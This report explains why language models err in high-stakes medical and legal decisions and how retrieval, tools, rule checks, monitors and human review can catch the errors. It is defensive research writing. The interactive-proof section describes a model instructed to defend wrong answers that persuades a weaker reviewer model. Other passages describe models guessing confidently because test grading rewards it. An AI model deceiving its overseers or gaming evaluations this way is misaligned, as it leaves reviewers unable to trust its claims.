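# External checks and human oversight for high-stakes decisions made with language models

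## What a language model lacks when it decides, and what can be checked from outside

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text one short piece (a token) at a time. Professionals now rely on such models for clinical decision support, legal guidance, hiring and policy advice, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026). Some of that work ends in a high-stakes decision, meaning one where a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or rights and is hard to undo. Choosing a drug dose usually qualifies, as does refusing an insurance claim for surgery.

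External checks exist because a model can write just as fluently when it gets a high-stakes decision wrong as when it gets it right. An external check is a component, separate from the model's own generation, whose result can change whether or how people use the output. A calculator or a pharmacist can serve as one.

### Two sources for every answer

Everything in a model's answer comes either from its weights or from its input. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusted until the model predicted a huge body of text well. The input consists of the question, the developer's instructions, and any documents or records that a person or another program has added. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) calls knowledge in the weights "parametric knowledge" and knowledge in the input "contextual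 knowledge".

A language model answers by computing a probability for every token that could come next, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. No step in this loop gathers outside information. Models that reason at length before answering write their reasoning into the same text, which helps them combine the information they already have but adds no new facts about a patient or a statute. If a model appears to look something up, a surrounding program has run the search and added the result to the model's input.

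The weights also go out of date, because they change only when the developer retrains the model, which is expensive, or edits individual facts, which can unintentionally alter others. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of the Argentina men's football team, who were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final. A model trained before that final holds the old answer. Even when the input includes the new result, models sometimes answer from what they memorised, especially when the subject is a common one. Augenstein's group found that misleading passages easily changed models' answers about facts that never change, while facts that change regularly were harder to update. A clinic or a court would want the reverse. The group also found that conflicts between memorised facts and the input are rarer with documents from real searches than in test sets designed to provoke them.

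### How decisions go wrong

Some facts never made it into the weights. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of what follows. They start from the observation that producing true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones, since anyone could turn a model into a sorter by asking whether it gives a statement more than some threshold probability. From this they derive that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a sorter. For facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of private people, the bound takes a concrete form:

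error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies. The small terms shrink as the training set and the number of possible wrong answers grow. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The theorem covers base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. Error is still avoidable, because a system that answered only from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything.

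Other facts were true during training but have changed since. The football title is a harmless example. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a more serious one, in which a credit associate checking whether a fund may add to a position must find the version of the fund's mandate in force on the day of the meeting.

Training cannot give a language model a fact about a patient that nobody wrote down. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, measured what happens when software treats every undocumented finding as normal. In 1,200 synthetic emergency cases built around six standard clinical calculators, this assumption put 8.5% of patients into a lower risk category than the correct one. Real notes often have such gaps, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the risk category.

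A model could ask for the facts it lacks. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems with a known number of missing facts. The models noticed that something was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high, and they often stopped asking too soon. They solved the logic problems when given all the missing values, so their weakness was in asking. Huang and colleagues mostly tested models of the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generation. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did well in Vera Zúñiga's cases. When it was free to question a simulated clinician, it reached the right category 99.6% of the time. When the clinician sometimes gave a wrong answer or none, that fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for a system in which ordinary code chose the questions and made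 the decision.

A language model can miscalculate even when it has every relevant fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The model reads text in tokens several letters long, which obscures the spelling. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out before answering and counts correctly. Working step by step removes much of this kind of error, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer as a calculator does.

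A model can also misapply a rule even when its facts and arithmetic are correct. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how fast the kidneys clear the blood, requires a body weight, but conventions differ on whether to use the patient's actual weight, an ideal weight for their height or an adjusted weight. Vera Zúñiga's code matched the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, a public test of medical calculation, on only 51% of notes for this formula, because the key switches between the three weights according to body-mass index. The code matched the key on every note for four other calculators. Anyone who automates the formula has to decide first which convention to follow.

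When a model lacks a fact, it sometimes fills the gap with a plausible invention and states it confidently. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of this behavior to grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) describes a dilemma in training. Teaching a model to admit ignorance can lead it to withhold things it knows,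 while training it only on correct answers pushes it to guess.

### Confident errors in the models of 2026

Stronger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly and left around 9% unanswered or only partly answered, so when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 were better at holding back, giving wrong answers in only 4% of the cases where they failed to give the right one. Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy, so these scores describe performance on hard material, not everyday queries. Newer releases do not always abstain more. Anthropic reported that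 Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions of this kind and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

Giving a model access to the relevant documents does not make its answers reliable either. Sánchez gave flagship models from six companies, including Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a folder of invented financial documents and tools to search it. When the folder held only relevant documents, the models answered between 83% and 89% of questions correctly. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, they answered between 68% and 81% correctly, and between 5.7% and 32.5% of all answers were wrong ones that the model chose to give before its search budget ran out. The 5.7% figure is for Fable 5, which used up its budget on more than half the questions. The models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because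 Sánchez audited the automatic grader and found that several of the study's conclusions were sensitive to it.

Missing information produces a similar pattern in medicine. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and tested whether four models noticed. They gave a confident, definitive answer anyway in 8% to 33% of cases, according to grading by models from other companies. The same four scored 92% to 96% on complete medical exam questions. The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable, which would inflate the failure rate. The grading models may also have been too lenient, which could lower the rate by more. On a subsample of 50 replies, they rated 66% to 84% as appropriately cautious, compared with 52% for the stricter of two independent clinicians.

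Models' errors would matter less if their stated confidence showed when they were likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models were better calibrated than the human tester, so good calibration is possible. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular dose cannot rely on how confident the model sounds, or assume that this year's model has fixed the problem.

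### Verification and oversight

Verification means checking whether a model's output is right, while oversight concerns who may stop or change it. A hospital can have one without the other. Software may correctly flag a dangerous dose on a screen that nobody with authority watches, or a doctor with full authority may have no practical way to tell whether the dose is right. Karnatak and colleagues argue that users can lack adequate grounds for relying on even an accurate output if they cannot inspect the evidence behind it and contest the result. Sánchez argues that the person who signs off on a decision is accountable for it, and so needs a "receipt" that traces each claim to its evidence.

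Verifying a decision also requires knowledge. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate 5,000 partial records of an AI agent's diagnostic work, step by step. The judge's ratings did not reliably separate work that led to correct diagnoses from work that led to wrong ones when it relied on its weights alone, but they did when its input also included the relevant clinical guideline. So it makes sense to sort external checks by the information each one adds.

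| Component | What it can know that the model does not | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: searching a document collection and placing the passages found in the model's input | Recent or private text, such as a revised drug label | Whether the text is correct or fits this case; anything missing from the collection |
| Tools: calculators and databases | An exact result; a live record, such as this morning's blood test | Whether someone entered the right values; anything nobody recorded |
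| Formal rule check: program logic that tests an output against a specification, the written, machine-readable statement of what it must satisfy | Whether the output breaks a written rule, with the same verdict every time | Whether the facts it receives are true; situations no rule covers |
| Monitor: a second model or classifier that examines the output | Errors the first model missed; any material that only the monitor receives | Facts absent from its own training and input |
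| Human review | The person concerned, and circumstances outside the record | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time, evidence or expertise to find out |

The table describes what each component could catch at best. How much it catches in practice depends on how many outputs are wrong and on its catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it flags. When the component is a person, it also depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one has, or could get, evidence against it.

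### A dosing decision

Suppose a clinic's assistant, built on a language model, must choose a dose of drug X for a 78-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Drug X and its label are invented, and the label calls for half the dose when kidney clearance is below 30 mL/min. The patient's record gives her creatinine but not her clearance, so a person or a program must estimate it, for instance with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which uses age, weight, sex and creatinine. If the dose is too high for her kidneys, the drug may accumulate, and nobody can undo the dose once she has swallowed it.

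If the model didn't learn the label in training, or the manufacturer has revised it since, retrieval can add the current text to the input, provided the clinic's collection has it. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors in the clearance. A rule check catches the error if the model has the correct clearance and label but still prescribes the wrong one of the two doses. If the model invents a special dose for elderly patients, a monitor given the label can detect that the label contains no such dose.

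A creatinine value that is three weeks old is harder to catch. Suppose the woman has since become dehydrated and her kidneys have worsened. A database query can find a newer result if the laboratory has one. If there is none, the calculator will use the old value and the resulting dose will pass the rule check. A nurse or doctor who sees that she is unwell can order a new blood test before anyone gives the drug.

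## Why a model checking itself differs from a check with new information

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the same model to do it. In the dosing case, the assistant could redo the Cockcroft–Gault estimate. For this patient the formula gives (140 − 78) × 55 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.6), or about 25 mL/min. If the first answer was 52, a second pass may well catch the error. But if her kidney function has worsened since the last blood test, the assistant can't detect the change by rereading the old result.

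### The data-processing argument

A model computes a critique from its weights and its input, choosing tokens partly at random. The first answer, which the critique examines, came from the same weights and input, so it brings in nothing from outside. The random choices work like dice and have no connection to the patient. A critique can therefore reflect the truth only as far as the weights and the original input do. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, puts this as

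I(truth; critique) ≤ I(truth; weights, input)

The mutual information I(A; B) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A on average, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Nobody can learn more about the truth from the critique than the weights and the input already contain. Once the weights and the input are fully known, the only new thing in the critique is randomness unrelated to the truth. Adding the critique to them therefore adds no information about the truth, and the critique alone cannot contain more than all three together.

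*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies the theorem to a program that tries to identify the misconception behind a pupil's wrong algebra answer. When several misconceptions would produce the same answer, reasoning longer about that answer adds no information about which one the pupil holds. The pupil's written working or reply to a new question can provide some information.

The limit stays where it is if someone asks the same model many times. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove that it covers any procedure that only queries a fixed model, including long reasoning and votes over many samples. They also derive a minimum error rate for questions with *m* equally likely answers:

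error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log *m*

Here *I* is the information the model has about the right answer, and "I don't know" counts as an error. For a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would fail 99.7% of the time, but no prompt can bring the failure rate below 88%.

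A new record or measurement adds the term I(truth; record | weights, input) to the right-hand side of the inequality. This term is the information about the truth that the record carries beyond what the model already had. It is zero for a second copy of the old lab report but may be large for a fresh blood test. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) uses the same reasoning to define a reliability ceiling for each task as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. The ceiling for arithmetic is 100%, because the question fixes the answer. For medical diagnosis it is lower, and more tests can raise it. For creative writing, no added context can raise it to 100%, because what counts as right depends partly on taste.

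Zhao and colleagues measured the difference by giving GPT-5 mini questions that require hard-to-find documents. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than ten percentage points. The theorem does not predict this rise, which happened because the model became more willing to answer. When another model, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned for longer about short factual questions, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case it went from a wrong guess, "maybe in 2005", to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without having found any new information.

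### Information that is present but badly used

The inequality caps how informative a critique can be, but a first answer may fall far short of the cap. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them, yet a reader without that power can predict almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to run:

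I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The usable information X carries about Y is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in the family V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing X. Decrypting a message about someone's plans raises its usable information about those plans, while its mutual information with them stays the same. Computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it.

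For example, if a model miscalculates a patient's creatinine clearance as 52, it can correct the error by working through the formula again. It needs no new information, because the patient's age, weight, sex and creatinine level already determine the result.

Facts in the weights can also be hard to reach. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of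 the stored facts that models did not know directly. However, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be invented too.

These results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning on can help and that the gain levels off as the reasoning gets longer. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers likely prioritise it in training.

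### What self-checking has achieved

Early tests of how much a model gains from a second pass were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again in light of the review. Earlier work had reported large gains from this routine, but it had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues used the same signal, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on common-sense questions. When the model had to decide for itself, two rounds lowered its scores to 74.7% and 41.8%. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the mathematics problems. The stopping signal was an external check that was never wrong, and it prevented the models from abandoning right answers.

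Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the mathematics problems. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. A different model may add different information, but it can also share the first one's errors. *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in small models trained to repair their own solutions. The repairs helped when GPT-4 decided which solutions needed them, but the small models struggled to make that decision themselves.

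Later work found tasks where models do recognise their own right answers. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each of 15 problems from a mathematics competition and then score each solution repeatedly for correctness. A single attempt solved one problem, a majority vote solved four, and picking the highest-scoring solution solved eight. On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model scored the correct solution at 98% and none of the solutions that answered 1 above 36%. Scoring therefore found, without new information, a correct answer that the majority vote missed. However, a single run on fifteen problems is a small test, and the method takes thousands of model calls per question.

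Self-checking helps most where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. In the satisfiability problem, a solver must find true-or-false values for a set of variables that meet a long list of conditions. Finding them can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. An ordinary program can do this exactly, so nobody needs a model for that step. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that a second pass removed about 66% of errors on this task, averaged over five models, and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. All five models also improved on difficult expert questions, but by less. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the most accurate of the five at the start, corrected 10.6% of its answers but turned 9.3% from right to wrong,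 so its accuracy barely rose.

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net effect as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

where A is the initial accuracy, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Two Llama models in the study had the same recovery rate, 35%. The smaller one, on school mathematics, had a harm rate of 19.1% and still gained 25.5 percentage points, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. The larger one, on yes-or-no reading questions, had a harm rate of just 5.4% and lost 1.1 points, because about 89% of its first answers were right. Across 29 open-weight models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions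 and 10 of 28 on the mathematics. A clinic would presumably deploy only a model that is usually right, and for such a model even a low harm rate can cancel the benefit.

Developers can also train a model to judge its own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three small Qwen models each wrote eight solutions to every math training problem. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer, and the model then earned a reward for correctly judging whether its solution was right. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions kept the model from scoring well by always giving the same verdict.

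Training the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, to judge solutions raised its accuracy in judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%. Training it to solve problems instead left that accuracy at 46.0%. The largest model, with 7 billion weights, reached 69.5% after training to judge and 68.8% after training to solve. Training to judge also improved the models' ability to solve problems. After this training, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 38.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 38.9% after ordinary training to solve problems, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

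These gains are compatible with the data-processing inequality because the reference answers came from outside the model, and training stored some of their information in the weights. After training, the bound applies again with the new weights. The method is therefore limited by the reference answers available for training, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on mathematics with small models. Even their best judge was wrong about three times in ten.

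### How a weaker checker can question a stronger author

A human reviewer often has to judge arguments that they could not have produced. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s as interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier by answering questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the theory to a person questioning a language model and allows for mistakes by both.

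A model might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. To check this, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, this check exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says, because the model controls neither the draw nor the records. Asking the model for a fuller explanation gives no such guarantee, since a model can explain a false claim persuasively.

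Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes one check carried out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check, as performed, with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Each pass multiplies a running evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/*q̄*. The reviewer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/*δ*, and rejects it after any failed check or when the allotted rounds run out. The theory offers two guarantees:

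- **Soundness:** the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to deceive. This requires valid values of *q* and *c* at every point in the conversation.
- **Completeness:** the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the rounds, where *a* is the lowest chance that the model answers a question adequately. This also requires enough rounds for the score to reach the threshold.

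Each added check lowers both acceptance bounds. True and false claims alike must pass another test, in which the model may cite the wrong record or the person may misread it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) with a quick random test that detects a wrong product at least half the time. With *δ* at 5%, the score passes the threshold of 20 on the fifth check, when the bound on accepting a wrong product is 3.3% and a correct product has at least a 91.1% chance of acceptance. A sixth check at the same reliability would lower these figures to about 1.6% and 89%, so a reviewer who wanted to accept at least 90% of correct products would have to stop at five.

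In the same example, multiplying the matrices in full would be an exact test if the person made no mistakes. But this task is more demanding, and with a 6.2% chance of a slip, the theory cannot guarantee that the test meets the 5% target. The comparison depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. Halving the figure for full multiplication brings that test within the target too.

The method needs many checks when each one covers little. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, meeting the 5% target takes more than 300 random checks. The organizer could go through the whole list three times in that time. Random questioning therefore suits claims where any error shows up in many places, as in the matrix test. A nurse who asks the dosing assistant which creatinine value it used, and when the laboratory took it, might expose the stale result.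 However, she can't calculate *q* from the theory, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a dose can be wrong.

The study had no human participants, so the values of *a* and *c* for real reviewers remain unknown. An average success rate would not be enough to determine them, because soundness needs a *c* that holds even when a model presents accurate material in a confusing way. Zhang and colleagues did run simulations with a second model as the reviewer, but without prescribed checks or an evidence score. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 when Sonnet had also been told that its questioner was a smaller model. On harder expert questions with no deception, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, possibly because it lacked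 the knowledge to challenge them. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with human reviewers that would keep the claims and total time the same and compare one check of the whole argument, a series of small checks with all the evidence laid out, and the same small checks with evidence supplied on request.

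## Retrieval: tying an answer to documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines retrieval with a language model. It supplies facts that the model's weights lack and lets the answer cite sources that a reader can open. Both benefits depend on several steps, any of which can fail.

### From a collection to a cited answer

Software first splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long. A cut in the wrong place can remove a passage's meaning. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, cites an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that names "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities. The item alone contains no rule, because the ban on taxing them appears in the clauses above it. Converting a table to plain text can also lose the link between a dose and its row.

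The software then indexes the chunks. A keyword index records which words occur where. An embedding index uses a model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings work better with paraphrase, but they also match passages that only share a theme. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tested a question from someone whose former partner kept entering her house, and two systems returned a case in which police entered a murder suspect's trailer.

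When a user asks a question, the software compares it with the index, but the question may not name the issue that matters. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked a legal tool whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence.

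Next, the software ranks the matches and inserts the best ones into the model's input. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that searches images of about 350,000 journal pages. A first search picks 2,000 candidates, and a second model reads short summaries of them and keeps 100. The answering model receives only the top 10 pages and the top 20 summaries, so a page ranked fiftieth never reaches it. Inserting every match would not reliably solve this, because models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long input.

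Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages and its weights, and the system attaches citations. In one Westlaw tool, some statements from overruled cases appeared without a citation, so a lawyer would not see Westlaw's warning that the case was bad law. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged.

Chen and colleagues sorted their system's errors on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions, by cause:

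| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval miss: the search did not bring up a relevant page | 35.9% |
| Filter miss: the search found a relevant page, but the second model dropped it | 19.7% |
| Misreading: the answering model had a relevant page and drew the wrong conclusion | 29.5% |
| Query drift: the model rewrote its search query and went off topic | 14.9% |

More than half of the errors arose because the search missed the evidence or the filter removed it. More careful reading would not have fixed those errors, although a model that already knew the answer might not have needed the page. Retrieval still raised accuracy on these questions from 71.4% to 79.4%. One person assigned the causes, and the shares come from one system answering exam questions, so another system could fail at different steps.

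### Real, supporting, applicable and true

A citation can fail even when the link works, so it helps to separate four properties.

The source must exist. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that is not in them.

A cited source must also support the claim. The same tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the view that a defrauded lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan, but the Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. A statement is misgrounded if it cites a real source that does not support it.

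The source must also be current and apply to the case at hand. Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard. The decision it linked to was real and had not been overturned, but the standard it described came from an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists what a checker has to consider, including the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the standing of the source.

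Whether a claim is true is separate from whether its citation supports it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement was true when they wrote, but *Miranda* is about police questioning and doesn't support it.

The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose an earlier label for drug X called for half the dose only when kidney clearance was below 20 mL/min, and the manufacturer has since raised that threshold to 30. The patient's clearance is about 25. If the assistant retrieves the old label, it can calculate her clearance correctly, recommend the full dose and cite the relevant sentence. The recommendation is grounded, meaning that the cited source supports it, but the dose is twice what she should get.

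Similarity search does little to keep out the old label, because the two labels differ by one number and match any question about the dose almost equally well. De Martim argues that software should record when each version of a rule was in force and select the right one by explicit, reproducible logic. The software also needs to record when each version entered the collection, since a rule can take effect before anyone files it. For drug X, such a system would exclude the old label once the clinic had loaded the new one, but until then it would treat the old label as current.

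### Tests of commercial legal tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of retrieval in commercial products. Vendors had advertised their legal research tools as avoiding hallucinations, and one promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and preregistered them, filing them publicly before the test so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts of cases, and 22 rested on a false premise.

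People with legal expertise graded every response by hand. They labelled a response hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They labelled it accurate if it was correct and properly sourced, and incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no sources for its key claims. Another grader independently checked 48 of the responses and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

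| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working without retrieval. The rates count whole answers, so longer answers have more chances to include a mistake, which may explain part of Westlaw's result. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Westlaw's tool often found a relevant case but misread it, for example by presenting one side's argument as the court's decision.

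Magesh and colleagues use "misgrounded" more broadly than this report does, applying it also to citations of overruled or inapplicable cases. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on checking legal citations, blurs the definition further by citing their study as finding fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses. That citation is itself misgrounded, because the study is real and the numbers are right, but the numbers cover every kind of false statement and unsupported citation, not only fabricated ones.

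Both vendors objected to the study. Its first version had tested only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, the company that owns Westlaw. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company replied that this product was not meant for researching primary law and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The researchers had asked for access to that tool three times, and the company had refused. It granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool then hallucinated about twice as often as the other two products.

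Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers really ask. It also said that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw. This objection has some force, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose and say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools err in everyday use. But Thomson Reuters did not publish its test data, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of questions.

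LexisNexis defended a narrower promise in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, writing that it promises "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination. According to a company statement in Legal Dive, "linked" means that the user can open the reference. A tool could keep that promise even if it cited the same irrelevant case for every claim. The study therefore refutes the broad advertising claims, although a law firm cannot learn from it what error rate to expect.

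The figures also describe products from March to May 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates the current flagship tools, Protégé from LexisNexis and the August 2025 release of CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters, so 17% and 33% can't be used as error rates for those tools. The newer tools haven't ended the problem, though. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeals court found false quotations from real authorities in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

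### Newer results

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, put 200 US legal research questions to three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers (*VLAIR*, October 2025). LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four products scored within four points of one another and did better than the lawyers. Alexi gives its own accuracy as 80%, against 71% for the lawyers. An answer counted as accurate only if nothing in it was wrong, so about one in five of Alexi's answers contained an error, as did more than one in four of the lawyers'.

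The test does not cover the products that Magesh and colleagues examined. The market leaders were missing from the published results, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. If vendors with poor scores are more likely to withhold them, published comparisons will make the industry's products look better than they are.

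Stronger general models have not reliably fixed citation errors either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

CanLegalRAGBench examines what retrieval contributes by controlling the search. A model wrote its 532 questions from real Canadian court decisions, and law students and a paralegal were hired to answer them. Three models then answered the same questions under two conditions. In the first, the search could return passages only from the decisions that the human answer relied on. In the second, it had to find relevant decisions in the whole collection.

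A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split each answer into single claims and computed

groundedness = claims supported by a retrieved passage ÷ all claims in the answer

The accuracy score works the same way but counts the claims that the expert's answer supports.

| | Groundedness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search limited to the right decisions | 75–80% | 58–63% |
| Search of the whole collection | 71–77% | 42–49% |

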